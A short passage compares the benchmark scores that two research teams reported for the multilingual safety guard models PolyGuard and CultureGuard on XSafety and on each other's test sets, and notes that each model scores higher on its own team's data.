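The two teams reported different scores for PolyGuard on XSafety. Kumar and colleagues reported 35% outside English and 72% in English, while Joshi and colleagues reported 64.5% overall. Different labels and mixes of languages probably explain much of the gap. Each team's guard model also scored higher than the other's on requests from that team's dataset. PolyGuard led CultureGuard by 84.7 to 78.9 on the PolyGuard test, and CultureGuard led by 85.6 to 84.9 on its own.
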